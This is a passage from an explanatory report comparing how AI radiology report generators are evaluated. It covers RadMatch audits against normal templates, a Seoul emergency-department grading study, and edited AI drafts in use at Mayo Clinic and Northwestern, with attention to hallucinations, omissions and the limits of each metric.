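Totals can agree even when individual decisions are wrong, because errors can cancel out, so Corbière and colleagues also had radiologists check RadMatch's individual decisions. Three radiologists each reviewed 20 studies, 60 in all, most of them CT scans. Nearly all the drafts came from report-writing models. For each of 1,091 items, the radiologists confirmed or corrected the match, the error call and the grades.

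The radiologists confirmed 98.5% of RadMatch's matches and 99.4% of its decisions that there was no error. They agreed that 93.6% of the items it had counted as errors were errors of some kind. RadMatch was again weakest at judging significance. Of the 100 errors it had called significant, the radiologists kept 75, downgraded 21 to insignificant and rejected four. They also raised ten errors to significant and added three that RadMatch had not listed. RadMatch therefore tends to overstate significance, most of all for abdominal CT, where the radiologists kept 43 of the 61 errors it had called significant.

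RadMatch's mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel, so its count of significant errors was within one of the corrected count in 53 of the 60 studies. That is accurate enough to compare models over hundreds of reports. A hospital using RadMatch's list to decide whether a single report is safe would have to check every error marked significant, and could not assume that those marked routine were harmless.

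These rates probably make RadMatch look better than it is, because the radiologists saw its decisions before giving their own, and it's easier to accept a reasonable decision than to reach the same one independently. Only one radiologist reviewed each study, and another might have downgraded a different 21.

### Report generators against a normal template

Corbière and colleagues then used RadMatch to score ten chest X-ray models and 13 CT models. Their baseline was a version of Report C, a single normal report taken from each dataset's training data and used for every patient. CRIMSON makes the same comparison by giving a normal template a score of zero. Because the template contains no abnormal findings, a model can beat it only by correctly reporting more significant findings than it invents.

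The table gives significant errors per report. The last column counts the models that beat the template by a statistically significant margin.

| Dataset | Scan | Template | Best model | Models that beat the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray | chest X-ray | 0.38 | 0.37 (MAIRA-2) | 0 of 10 |
| MIMIC-CXR | chest X-ray | 2.53 | 2.08 (CheXagent-2) | 3 of 10 |
| CheXpert Plus | chest X-ray | 2.98 | 2.19 (MAIRA-2) | 3 of 10 |
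| CT-RATE | chest CT | 2.11 | 1.67 (NV-Reason-CT) | 2 of 11 |
| CTRG-Chest | chest CT | 2.39 | 2.63 (CT-CHAT) | 0 of 10 |
| Merlin-CT | abdominal CT | 5.34 | 5.38 (nnFoundationViT) | 0 of 10 |
| AMOS-MM | abdominal CT | 2.41 | 2.79 (NV-Reason-CT) | 0 of 10 |

CheXagent-2, CheXOne and MAIRA-2 beat the template on MIMIC-CXR. Most IU-Xray patients are healthy, so the template is already nearly right and leaves little room for improvement. Of the 41 CT results, two were better than the template, one matched it and 38 were worse, by up to 3.2 significant errors per report.

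The Merlin-CT results show why CT models struggle. The template missed 5.34 significant findings per report and invented none. The best model, nnFoundationViT, missed 4.07, or 1.27 fewer, but it also invented or misdescribed 1.31, so it made about as many errors in total as the template.

Some false claims evidently don't come from the scan. A model also called Merlin stated that the patient had had a hysterectomy, the surgical removal of the uterus, in 84% of the Merlin-CT studies. The figure was 86% among male patients, identified by the radiologist's description of a prostate. RadMatch classes a removed organ as notable, so each false report of a hysterectomy counts as a significant error. The error is easy to catch in a man, but in a woman it could lead a doctor to stop considering the uterus as a source of her symptoms.

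CT-CHAT has a less obvious version of the same problem. It reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 57% of the CT-RATE patients who had it according to the radiologist and in 49% of those who didn't. For NV-Reason-CT, the figures were 47% and 11%. As with the image swaps described earlier, CT-CHAT's small gap suggests that its reports of atelectasis hardly depend on the image.

Other models err towards normal reports. In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) found that four existing models wrote nearly the same few reports for many CT-RATE patients, a failure they call template collapse. The models scored well on measures of wording shared with the radiologists' reports, but detected at most 17% of the abnormalities on average. For the rarest quarter of the 18 abnormalities tested, they detected between 0% and 9%.

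Their remedy separates detection from writing. One network looks for each of the 18 abnormalities, a search retrieves reports on similar patients, and a language model with no further training on CT reports writes the text. This raised the average detection rate to 65%, which was almost equal for rare and common findings. But precision averaged 41%, so most of the abnormalities it reported may still have been wrong. A model like this could miss far fewer findings than the template and still make more errors in total.

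Metrics that reward normal statements can hide this. GREEN ranked the template above every model on three of the four CT datasets. CheXbert, whose labels mostly record abnormalities, ranked the template last on both chest CT datasets.

RadMatch's main count also puts the template first on three of the four, but that doesn't make the template safe, since it conveys 1% of the significant findings on Merlin-CT. It ranks first because a false claim counts as much as a miss. Corbière and colleagues found that seven of the 41 CT results would beat the template if a false claim counted half as much as a miss, and 13 would if it counted a quarter as much. Even for a hospital that considers a miss four times as bad as a false claim, most of these results would be no better than a fixed text.

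The comparison puts some of the models at a disadvantage. In 27 of the 41 cases, the model had not trained on the dataset it was tested on, and it did worse than the template in all 27. CTRG-Chest has degraded images and machine-translated reports. The models also received no earlier scans, although RadMatch penalises them for not saying that a finding is new or growing. Excluding those errors changes one outcome, with nnFoundationViT then beating the template on Merlin-CT. Training on the same dataset didn't always help. HoloCT-4B had trained on most of the AMOS-MM patients used in the test, but it still made 3.49 significant errors per report, against 2.41 for the template.

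### Findings that may be real but unreported

RadMatch uses the radiologist's report as its reference, so it counts a correct finding as fabricated if the radiologist left it out. Corbière and colleagues give a likely example. NV-Reason-CT described a tube running from the oesophagus into the stomach of a patient with a breathing tube. Such patients often have a feeding tube, but the radiologist's report doesn't mention one, so RadMatch counted a significant error. If many of the claims that RadMatch counted as false are like this one, the scores overstate the template's success.

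Corbière and colleagues reply by calculating how common such cases would have to be for NV-Reason-CT to match the template's error count. On AMOS-MM, the model made 55 unsupported significant claims per 100 reports and 38 more significant errors per 100 reports than the template, so 38 of the 55 claims (69%) would have to be harmless. On CTRG-Chest, the figure is 43%. If the claims were true findings that the radiologist had missed or left out, about half as many would be enough, because each one would remove an error from the model's count and add one to the template's.

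For AMOS-MM that still means about one claim in three. Radiologists do leave out many visible findings, but mostly minor ones, and RadMatch considers all of these claims significant. Its tendency to overstate significance could account for some of them. But radiologists in the audit downgraded or rejected only a quarter of its significant calls, and the same tendency inflates the template's count of missed findings. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for these two datasets, but not for Merlin-CT, where nnFoundationViT would draw level if just 3% of its unsupported claims were harmless. The Merlin-CT result is best treated as a tie.

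The calculation shows how many unreported findings would overturn the result, but not how many there are, because RadMatch doesn't use the scans.

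## Five models and radiologists compared in a Seoul emergency department

Unlike RadMatch, radiologists who grade reports can look at the scan. Lim and colleagues published a comparison in *European Radiology* in June 2026 in which three chest radiologists looked at each X-ray while grading reports from five models alongside the hospital radiologists' own. Individual findings were checked against a CT from the same day. The model that hallucinated most often was not the one that missed the most dangerous findings, largely because of how the study defined hallucination.

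### The patients and their six reports

The patients were adults who came to the emergency department of Seoul National University Hospital between January 2022 and April 2025 with fever, chills, or chest or breathing complaints. All had an X-ray and a CT on the same day. Of 1,037 patients with both scans, 478 were included, and most of the others were excluded because they had none of these symptoms. The included patients had a median age of 67, and nearly half were short of breath. Doctors don't order a CT for everyone, so these patients were probably sicker or harder to diagnose than most people who get a chest X-ray.

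AIRead is a closed system from the Korean company Soombit.ai. The other four models are open: Lingshu from Alibaba, MedGemma from Google DeepMind, MedVersa from Harvard, and MAIRA-2. Each model received a single frontal X-ray, with no patient history, side view or earlier scan. This put MAIRA-2 at a disadvantage because it is built to use all three. The study used a small version of MedGemma, with 4 billion parameters, and gave it the prompt "Describe this X-ray".

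Each grader read all six reports for every patient in random order, without being told who or what had written them. Each source received 1,434 grades. Graders may still have recognized the source from a report's length, as the median was 5 words for the radiologists, 10 for AIRead and 275 for MedGemma.

### The four grades

The first grade comes from RADPEER, a programme the American College of Radiology (ACR) developed so that radiologists could check one another's work. A radiologist interpreting a new scan often looks at the patient's previous one too, and according to ACR's *RADPEER* page, the radiologist then scores the colleague's earlier report. Facilities that want ACR accreditation for CT, MRI and several other kinds of scan must take part in some form of peer review, and RADPEER qualifies.

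A score of 1 means the reviewer agrees with the report. A score of 2 means an understandable miss and 3 an unacceptable one. The letter "a" marks a disagreement that is unlikely to matter clinically, and "b" one that is likely to. The worst score is therefore 3b, an unacceptable and clinically significant miss. (The wording in ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary* is gentler. There, a 3 concerns an interpretation that "should be made most of the time".)

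The other three grades were:

- **Acceptability**, from 1 (unsafe even after editing) to 4 (ready to sign). Under the standard criterion, a report passes if it needs at most minor revision. Under the stringent one, it must need no edits at all.
- **Hallucination**, a yes-or-no judgement in the sense described earlier: content that a single frontal X-ray cannot provide. This includes a size in centimetres, since the models had no information about scale.
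- **Clarity**, from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counting as clear.

Radiologists don't apply RADPEER very consistently. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 specialists scored 25 cases that a hospital had already flagged as discrepant. They disagreed in 20 cases about whether there was a discrepancy at all. Their kappa was only 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

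Scores also depend on whose work is scored. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* notes that routine peer review finds far fewer significant discrepancies than blinded studies, in which disagreement can reach 30% or more. Suggested reasons are that radiologists are reluctant to criticise colleagues and that research studies include more abnormal scans, which offer more to miss. A high miss rate in a blinded study of emergency patients is therefore less alarming than the same rate in a hospital's own records would be.

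The graders in Seoul agreed better than those in 2012, though still only moderately. Lim and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.39 for 3b, 0.42 for acceptability under the standard criterion and 0.67 for hallucination. The kappa for clarity was -0.10, slightly worse than chance. Hallucination was probably the easiest to agree on because a grader can often spot a reference to an earlier scan without interpreting the image.

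### Hallucinations and dangerous misses

The table lists the six sources from the lowest hallucination rate to the highest. Each figure is a percentage of grades.

| Source | Hallucination | Unacceptable significant miss (3b) | Any significant miss (2b or 3b) | Acceptable, standard | Acceptable, no edits | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1 | 13.9 | 30.3 | 74.3 | 43.5 | 78.1 |
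| AIRead | 0.3 | 5.3 | 20.3 | 84.5 | 58.2 | 82.9 |
| MedGemma | 5.4 | 16.8 | 27.9 | 71.4 | 42.9 | 69.7 |
| Lingshu | 11.0 | 43.0 | 57.1 | 41.1 | 25.3 | 88.0 |
| MedVersa | 12.3 | 25.9 | 38.4 | 63.7 | 39.7 | 88.4 |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4 | 24.5 | 36.8 | 65.6 | 37.3 | 78.4 |

Among the last three models, hallucinations rise from Lingshu to MedVersa to MAIRA-2, while 3b misses fall. MedVersa is close to one neighbour on each measure, so the main contrast is between Lingshu and MAIRA-2. MAIRA-2 hallucinated more than one and a half times as often as Lingshu, but Lingshu had far more dangerous misses, so a hospital that chose between them by hallucination rate would pick the more dangerous model.

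The two measures are somewhat related. Seven of the ten pairs of models are in the same order on both, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.4. AIRead ranks first on both measures and MedGemma second.

Lingshu's main failing was omission, which the study's definition of hallucination leaves out. According to labels that software extracted from the reports, Lingshu mentioned none of the nine pneumothoraces that CT confirmed. It also missed 79% of the pleural effusions. One of the nine patients was a 26-year-old man with chest pain and a large pneumothorax on the right. Lingshu didn't report it. MedVersa did, but added a statement about communication with a physician, and only that statement counted as a hallucination. (It isn't harmless, since a reader might assume that someone had already phoned the doctor.)

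Lim and colleagues don't count invented abnormalities as hallucinations either. A 66-year-old woman with fever had an X-ray that all the readers considered normal, yet Lingshu reported a breathing tube in her windpipe. The researchers classed this as a false positive, though most people would call it a hallucination.

The rest is mostly text about the circumstances of the scan, such as mentions of invented prior examinations, which a model can add to a correct finding. If the hospital gave the model the earlier scan, some of these statements would become legitimate comparisons.

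Hallucination rates were also higher for older patients. MAIRA-2 hallucinated in 21.0% of grades for patients aged 65 and over and 13.0% for younger ones, and MedGemma in 7.6% and 2.7%. The models weren't given patients' ages, but X-rays of older, sicker patients may resemble the training X-rays whose reports most often mention earlier scans and known illnesses.

The radiologists' rate of 0.1% is weak evidence of how radiologists write, because the study removed most of the reports that could have counted against them. It excluded 19 patients whose reports made comparisons and two whose reports relied heavily on clinical information. The hallucination analysis also left out three patients whose reports contained measurements. Including those 24 reports would have raised the radiologists' rate to close to 5%, about the same as MedGemma's, although the radiologists presumably had real earlier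 scans and histories to refer to. The one remaining hallucination was a false positive that one grader interpreted as a hallucination.

None of the three drafts for the invented 75-year-old contains a hallucination in this sense. The worn spine, tortuous aorta and cervical rib in Report A are invented, but an X-ray can show such findings. Reports B and C would get a 3b for missing the tension pneumothorax, while A would probably get an "a" score because its inventions are harmless. If A also called the effusion "unchanged since last week", it would be the only report containing a hallucination, but still the safest of the three.

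Other researchers have found higher rates of hallucinations, perhaps because they define them differently. Lee, Lee and Kwon (2023), in *Validation of a Deep Learning Chest X-ray Interpretation Model*, also rated hallucinations separately from false findings. They found hallucinations in about 24% of the reports by KARA-CXR, a model from the Korean company Kakao Brain, and in more than 60% of ChatGPT's.

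### Clear reports that miss the finding

Lingshu had the most dangerous misses but the second-highest clarity score, 88.0%, behind MedVersa's 88.4%. The radiologists scored 78.1%. A clinician who judged drafts by their clarity would trust Lingshu's about as much as MedVersa's, and more than the radiologists'.

MedGemma, by contrast, wrote long reports that listed many possibilities, sometimes in incomplete sentences. For the 26-year-old man, it reported the pneumothorax but suggested that the collapsed lung beneath it might be a tumour, infection, fluid or consolidation. Listing many possibilities helps a model's RADPEER score, because a reviewer looking for a finding will probably see it somewhere in the text. MedGemma's rate of significant misses of either kind, 27.9%, was statistically indistinguishable from the radiologists' 30.3%. But the reader still has to read the 275 words and decide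 which possibilities to take seriously.

The clarity scores deserve little weight. All three graders agreed on whether MedGemma's report was clear for only 15.3% of patients, and Lim and colleagues found that one grader systematically gave its list-format reports lower scores. If two graders had accepted every report and the third none, MedGemma would have scored 66.7%, close to its actual 69.7%. So its score mostly reflects one grader's dislike of the format, which readers used to longer reports might not share.

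### Checking the reports against CT

The graders judged each report by what they could see on the X-ray. After they had finished, one of the three reviewed each patient's CT for 15 kinds of abnormality. Software then extracted the same findings from the reports. Each cell in the table below gives sensitivity (the percentage of patients with the finding whose report mentions it), then specificity (the percentage of patients without the finding whose report doesn't mention it).

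| Finding on CT (patients) | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma | Lingshu | MedVersa | MAIRA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity (257) | 61 / 85 | 78 / 71 | 77 / 48 | 16 / 89 | 39 / 87 | 51 / 83 |
| Pleural effusion (202) | 43 / 97 | 68 / 92 | 72 / 75 | 21 / 90 | 48 / 97 | 44 / 91 |
| Nodule or mass (112) | 21 / 97 | 37 / 87 | 27 / 83 | 1 / 99 | 4 / 98 | 7 / 98 |
| Enlarged heart (75) | 21 / 98 | 87 / 78 | 73 / 81 | 87 / 62 | 69 / 87 | 72 / 86 |
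| Pneumothorax (9) | 78 / 99.8 | 78 / 100 | 22 / 98 | 0 / 99.6 | 44 / 99 | 56 / 99.6 |

MedGemma's lists of findings had low specificity. It reported an opacity (a hazy or solid patch in the lung) in 116 of the 221 patients who had none. High specificity can be misleading when a finding is rare. Lingshu's specificity for pneumothorax was 99.6%, but both of the pneumothoraces it reported were false. MedGemma reported eleven, of which nine were false.

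Researchers who use radiologists' reports as the answer key can penalize a model for correct findings. As the radiologists' column shows, the radiologists rarely mentioned something that wasn't there, but they mentioned only 87 of the 202 effusions and 16 of the 75 enlarged hearts. AIRead correctly reported 138 effusions and 65 enlarged hearts. At least 51 of those effusions and 49 of those enlarged hearts are missing from the radiologists' reports, so a metric that compared the two texts would count them as fabricated. A finding's absence from the radiologist's report is therefore weak evidence here that the model made it up.

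Not all of these omissions are mistakes. The radiologists' reports had a median length of five words, so they were evidently writing down only what seemed important, and an enlarged heart may already be known in a patient with a fever. Every patient also had a CT that day, and a radiologist who knew that a better scan was coming had little reason to describe the X-ray in detail.

CT has the opposite fault as a standard, because it shows things that an X-ray can't. It found fluid around the heart in 59 patients. The radiologists and four of the models reported none of these cases, and MedGemma reported three. CT also found miliary nodules, tiny spots scattered through the lungs, in ten patients, and neither the radiologists nor any of the models reported them. The woman whose report included a nonexistent breathing tube had faint opacities on CT that none of the readers could see on her X-ray.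 CT is therefore more useful for comparing reports based on the same X-ray and for confirming that a reported finding is real.

Lim and colleagues modelled their extraction software on CheX-GPT, and several of CheX-GPT's developers also worked on an early version of AIRead. The software may therefore recognise AIRead's phrasing a little more reliably than the other models' phrasing, which adds some uncertainty to the comparison.

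### AIRead's lead over the radiologists

AIRead did better than the radiologists on 3b misses, both acceptability criteria and clarity. But several features of the study gave AIRead an advantage, so these results don't establish that a model now writes better chest X-ray reports than radiologists do.

AIRead was trained on about 14 million X-rays with reports from 11 large Korean hospitals and from hospitals and clinics in the United States. It probably learned the brief style of local reports, which the graders were used to. The other models were trained mostly on American reports or on a mixture of medical images. X-rays made up only 13% of Lingshu's training examples. The other models might score higher in a hospital where longer reports are normal, or if given the patient history and earlier scans that some of them can use.

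Residents, who are still training in radiology, wrote most of the radiologist reports before March 2024. A nationwide strike then left board-certified radiologists to cover the emergency department in addition to their normal duties. The 3b rate was 13.3% in the first period and 15.8% in the second, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the misses. Some radiologists may also have seen the CT before finishing their reports, which would have made the radiologists look better than they were.

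The three graders seldom agreed about AIRead's worst errors. They made the same decision on whether to give a 3b for 411 of its 478 reports and split over the other 67. Since AIRead received only 76 such grades in total, at most three of its reports can have received a 3b from all three graders. By the same calculation, all three gave a 3b to at most 21 of the radiologists' reports, and possibly to none, but to at least 82 of Lingshu's. Lingshu's poor result is therefore reliable, while the gap between AIRead and the radiologists depends mostly on misses that only one or two graders considered unacceptable.

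The study's two senior authors also have a stake in the result. According to the preprint's disclosures, Saehoon Kim is Soombit.ai's chief technical officer and Hyungjin Kim is its medical director, and both own shares in the company. Woo Hyeon Lim, who has no connection with the company, controlled and analysed the data, and was also one of the three graders. This protects the analysis from bias better than it protects the design, which included the choice of models, prompts and definitions. A definition of hallucination that ignores invented abnormalities would favour any model trained to write short reports without comparisons, regardless of why the definition was chosen.

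Earlier studies did not find the same lead. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (2025), Hong, Ham and colleagues tested an early version of AIRead and counted a report as acceptable only if the radiologist would endorse it without changes. By that criterion, 70.5% of the model's reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports were acceptable. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes another study, in which Eui Jin Hwang of the same Seoul hospital and colleagues had seven chest radiologists judge a model's reports without a reference report. By the standard criterion, 88.4% were acceptable, similar to the radiologists' result. But the model's reports were more likely to need revision, according to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), and most of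 the radiologists surveyed did not consider them reliable enough to replace human ones.

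## AI drafts graded beside radiologists' reports at Mayo Clinic and Northwestern

Most hospitals that use AI drafts have a radiologist edit and sign each one, so the edited report is the one that matters to patients. At Mayo Clinic, radiologists who didn't know whether AI or a radiologist had written each report accepted nearly the same share of sentences from both. But they found critical errors in about one and a half times as many AI drafts as radiologists' reports. At Northwestern Medicine, radiologists who started from AI drafts finished sooner, and a blinded check found no loss of accuracy. However, the check was too small to detect an increase in serious errors as large as the difference found at Mayo.

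### Flamingo-CXR

Google researchers ran an early test of edited drafts. Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, adapted a general image-and-text model to write chest X-ray reports and called the result Flamingo-CXR. Sixteen radiologists in India judged its reports on 304 American cases from MIMIC-CXR and 250 from Indian hospitals, with two radiologists per case. (These figures come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* later published a version of the study.)

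In the first task, each radiologist saw the X-ray, the AI report and the original report, without knowing which report was which. They rated the AI report as equal or better in 43% of American cases and 60% of Indian ones. The preprint's abstract instead leads with the share of cases in which at least one of the two radiologists gave that rating, which was over 60% in both countries.

That rule favours the AI. If each radiologist independently accepted the AI report 43% of the time, at least one of the two would accept it in 1 - 0.57² = 68% of cases. Likewise, at least one would prefer the original in 1 - 0.43² = 82%. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) lists 77.7% and 56.1% for what appears to be the journal version, and those figures also depend on how many radiologists had to agree.

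In the second task, radiologists marked errors in one report at a time. They called an error significant if it could harm the patient or influence treatment. The table shows the average number of errors per report.

| Cases | AI, all errors | AI, significant | Original, all errors | Original, significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, normal | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| India, abnormal | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
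| US, abnormal | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Flamingo-CXR made slightly fewer errors than the radiologists on the Indian cases and about three times as many on the abnormal American ones. Tanno and colleagues point out that the American reports are more detailed and follow templates less, which makes them harder to imitate.

These counts probably miss many omissions. To record an error, radiologists selected a passage and chose one of three reasons: a wrong finding, a wrong location or a wrong severity. They could select a sentence that wrongly ruled out an effusion, but they had nothing to select if the report never mentioned the effusion.

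Tanno and colleagues then inserted the corrections into the AI drafts that had at least one, and had other radiologists compare the edited drafts with the original reports. After editing, at least one of two radiologists rated the draft equal to or better than the original report in 66% of the American cases, up from 54%, and in 80% of the Indian cases, up from 63%.

Some of the edits were poor, such as those that replaced a whole sentence with a single word like "Cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). The task also differed from ordinary reporting, because the editors didn't know whether a model had written the text and didn't have to sign it. The result is therefore weak evidence of how carefully a busy radiologist checks a draft.

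### MAIRA-X at Mayo Clinic

Microsoft and Mayo Clinic trained the model MAIRA-X, the successor to MAIRA-2, on 2.4 million of the clinic's chest X-ray studies. It receives the patient's earlier scan and report if they exist. Its developers paid special attention to catheters and tubes, because radiologists have to describe where each one ends and whether it has moved.

For the blinded comparison, Sharma and colleagues chose 600 studies. Half reflected the mix of patients in the emergency, intensive care and inpatient units where Mayo plans to use the model, and the other half all showed at least one tube or catheter. Nine radiologists took part, with two senior radiologists and a resident reading each report. They saw the X-rays, any earlier ones, and the report split into sentences. They could change or delete sentences or add missing ones, and they marked each error as critical or not. Sharma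 and colleagues dropped 39 studies with missing or invalid grades, which left 561 studies and 1,683 readings of each kind of report.

| What is counted | AI drafts | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that need a change | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Reports with an error in a sentence | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Reports with an omission | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Reports that need any change | 20.7% | 15.4% |
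| Reports with a critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Critical errors per report | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The AI's sentences were acceptable 97.4% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the radiologists'. The two look nearly identical by this measure, partly because most sentences in any report are routine and correct. A ten-sentence report with one dangerous sentence would still score 90%.

Counting sentences also misses omissions, where the two kinds of report differ most clearly. Omissions affected 12.7% of the drafts and 8.0% of the radiologists' reports, while errors within sentences were almost equally common in both. In one example, a report correctly described a shrinking pneumothorax on the left. A reader added a sentence saying that the flattened edge of the heart raised the possibility of a tension pneumothorax, and marked the omission as critical.

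Report A, with its three harmless inventions, can rank above or below Report B, which omits the tension pneumothorax, depending on whether graders score sentences or whole reports. B has the larger share of acceptable sentences, but only B contains a critical error.

Readers often disagreed about errors. In both the drafts and the radiologists' reports, more than 80% of errors were flagged by only one of the three readers. Residents also called more errors significant than senior radiologists did. The three most senior readers therefore reviewed every case that anyone had marked as critical and decided by majority. This lowered the share of reports with a critical error to 3.1% for the drafts and 1.2% for the radiologists.

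The senior readers overturned most of the critical marks against radiologists' reports but only about a third of those against AI drafts. This raised the ratio of the AI drafts' critical error rate to the radiologists' from about 1.5 to 2.6, though the difference between the rates barely changed, from 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. The ratio is imprecise because so few critical errors remained, but it does not support the idea that the drafts did worse only because readers were fussy.

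These rates also depend heavily on the study. In Seoul, graders found a clinically significant miss in 30.3% of their judgements of radiologists' reports, ten times Mayo's 3.0% for critical errors. The studies differed in their patients, reporting styles and definitions of a serious error. A hospital can't assume its own rate will be 4.6%, but the gap between drafts and radiologists' reports graded by the same readers is more informative.

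Mayo's results also come from a single site, and all the readers worked there. MAIRA-X remained weak at spotting misplaced tubes and catheters. Only 7.7% of the tubes and catheters in Mayo's data were misplaced, but these are the most likely to need immediate action, so Sharma and colleagues advise radiologists to check the position of every tube and catheter on the image.

### Drafts in daily use at Northwestern

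Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago, built its own model to draft reports for X-rays of any part of the body, usually within seconds, and put it into its reporting software. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) followed its use from November 2023 to April 2024. Radiologists could open the draft as a template and edit it, but they had to attest that they had interpreted the images independently.

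The study compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they began using them. The estimated average time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, a saving of 15.5%. The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be from about 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who never used the drafts showed no significant change over the same period.

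The time saved varied widely between radiologists. The supplement to *Efficiency and quality of generative AI-assisted radiograph reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and Teague, 2025) lists times for 22 radiologists, seven of whom were slower with drafts. Three radiologists accounted for 68% of the X-rays. One of them saved 59 seconds per report, while the other two saved less than three seconds each. By these figures, that one radiologist produced about four-fifths of all the time saved. Removing any single radiologist didn't change the overall conclusion, because the main analysis estimates the effect for a typical radiologist rather than adding up the hours saved. But a hospital may not see every radiologist save 15%.

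Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed, accuracy never seen before* emphasises gains of up to 40% and describes the drafts as 95% complete. Radiologists still added, deleted or replaced words equal to 31% of the draft's length for a typical chest X-ray, and 63% for other X-rays. Some of these edits must have been stylistic, but others changed the findings. In one example from the supplement, a radiologist changed "has improved" to "is unchanged" in a sentence about fluid in the lungs. In another, a radiologist added a new spot in the right lung that the model had not mentioned.

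Eight radiologists graded 800 signed reports, half written with AI drafts and half from before the drafts were introduced, without knowing which were which. They read the images themselves, then scored each report from 1 to 4 on whether its critical and non-critical findings were right. Scores with and without drafts did not differ significantly, nor did the rates of omissions or unsupported additions. The wording of chest reports scored better with drafts.

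This is reassuring about ordinary accuracy but not about rare, serious errors. Suppose radiologists made a critical error in 3.0% of reports without drafts and 4.6% with them, the same gap as at Mayo. In two groups of 400, that would be about 12 reports with critical errors versus 18, a difference that could easily arise by chance. By the usual formula, a study would need about 2,200 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

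Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to reports they have already signed. They found 16 in 11,980 reports written before the AI drafts were introduced and 17 in 11,980 reports written with them. But a radiologist adds a correction only if someone notices the error. Addenda, at 0.14% of reports, are far rarer than the critical errors that readers found at Mayo, so most serious errors probably never lead to an addendum.

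The study wasn't randomised, and radiologists chose when to use a draft. Each radiologist was compared with themselves, which removes differences in skill between radiologists. But if they used drafts mainly for simple cases, some of the time saved was due to the easier cases.

### Pneumothorax alerts

The same model could alert doctors to a pneumothorax before a radiologist opens the scan. Software searches each draft for a pneumothorax, then uses the patient's record to exclude cases that doctors probably know about, such as those following recent chest surgery. It also ignores any that the draft describes as tiny or stable. Northwestern ran this system on 97,651 X-rays without showing the alerts to anyone.

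The system flagged 78 X-rays, and the radiologist's report confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of them. Radiologists had contacted the patient's doctors about 33 unexpected pneumothoraces, and the system had flagged 24 of these, a sensitivity of 72.7%. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 85%. In the other nine cases, the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. Radiologists had described all but one of these nine as small, suspected or uncertain.

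The alerts might have helped some patients. One went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. Another patient's medical team noticed the pneumothorax only 11 hours after the X-ray, when the patient's oxygen level fell sharply. The system typically flagged an X-ray within 24 seconds, whereas radiologists typically took 24.5 minutes to notify doctors.

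The 72.7% figure leaves out any pneumothorax that both the draft and the radiologist missed, because the list of 33 comes from the radiologists' final reports. This matters most if the draft makes the radiologist less likely to look for one. Radiologists used drafts for only about 4% of the hospitals' X-rays during the study, so these missed cases probably had little effect on the figure. The effect could be much larger once most reports start from a draft.

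### CT drafts and Aidoc's First Read

Northwestern later extended its drafts to CT. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) describes conference results covering 52,230 CT scans from early 2025. Drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report, nearly a quarter of the usual time, and the rate of addenda didn't change. The time saved is much greater than for X-rays, but the addendum rate is a weak measure of safety for CT too. The publicly available CT models that Corbière and colleagues tested mostly did worse than a fixed normal template, so it would be useful to know how accurate Northwestern's CT drafts are before editing.

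Aidoc, which sells radiology AI, reports that AI drafts make radiologists more accurate. Its announcement of 30 November, published by Imaging Technology News as *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), describes a peer-review study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Independent specialists reviewed the reports without knowing which ones radiologists had written with Aidoc's drafting system, First Read. Yesil's *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (2026) summarises the result as significantly fewer major errors with the drafts.

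A study of this size could detect differences that Northwestern's 800 reports could not. But these are a company's results for its own product, and blinding the reviewers doesn't make the two groups of cases comparable. If radiologists used First Read more often for simple scans, they would make fewer errors with it even if the drafts had no effect.

In June 2026, Aidoc (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had granted First Read a Breakthrough Device Designation. The designation is meant to speed up access to promising devices for serious diseases. It is not an approval, and First Read is still investigational. It applies to four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays, so it doesn't cover the CT drafts in the November study. Aidoc's announcement lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily, among the known risks of such systems.

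### Which errors survive editing

A radiologist can check Report A's invented findings against the image, but nothing in Report B points to the missing pneumothorax. Omissions therefore probably survive editing more often than inventions, though a radiologist might also leave in a plausible invention, such as a worn spine in a 75-year-old, because it hardly seems worth checking.

Reading times indirectly support the worry about omissions. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays. AI assistance shortened readings from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds when the AI found nothing, but made no difference when it found something. Radiologists therefore saved time on the scans where any finding missed by the AI would be. The review doesn't class this system among the generative models that write drafts,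 and the shorter readings weren't necessarily worse, since most of those X-rays were normal. But a hospital could check for the same pattern by timing how long radiologists spend on drafts that report nothing abnormal.

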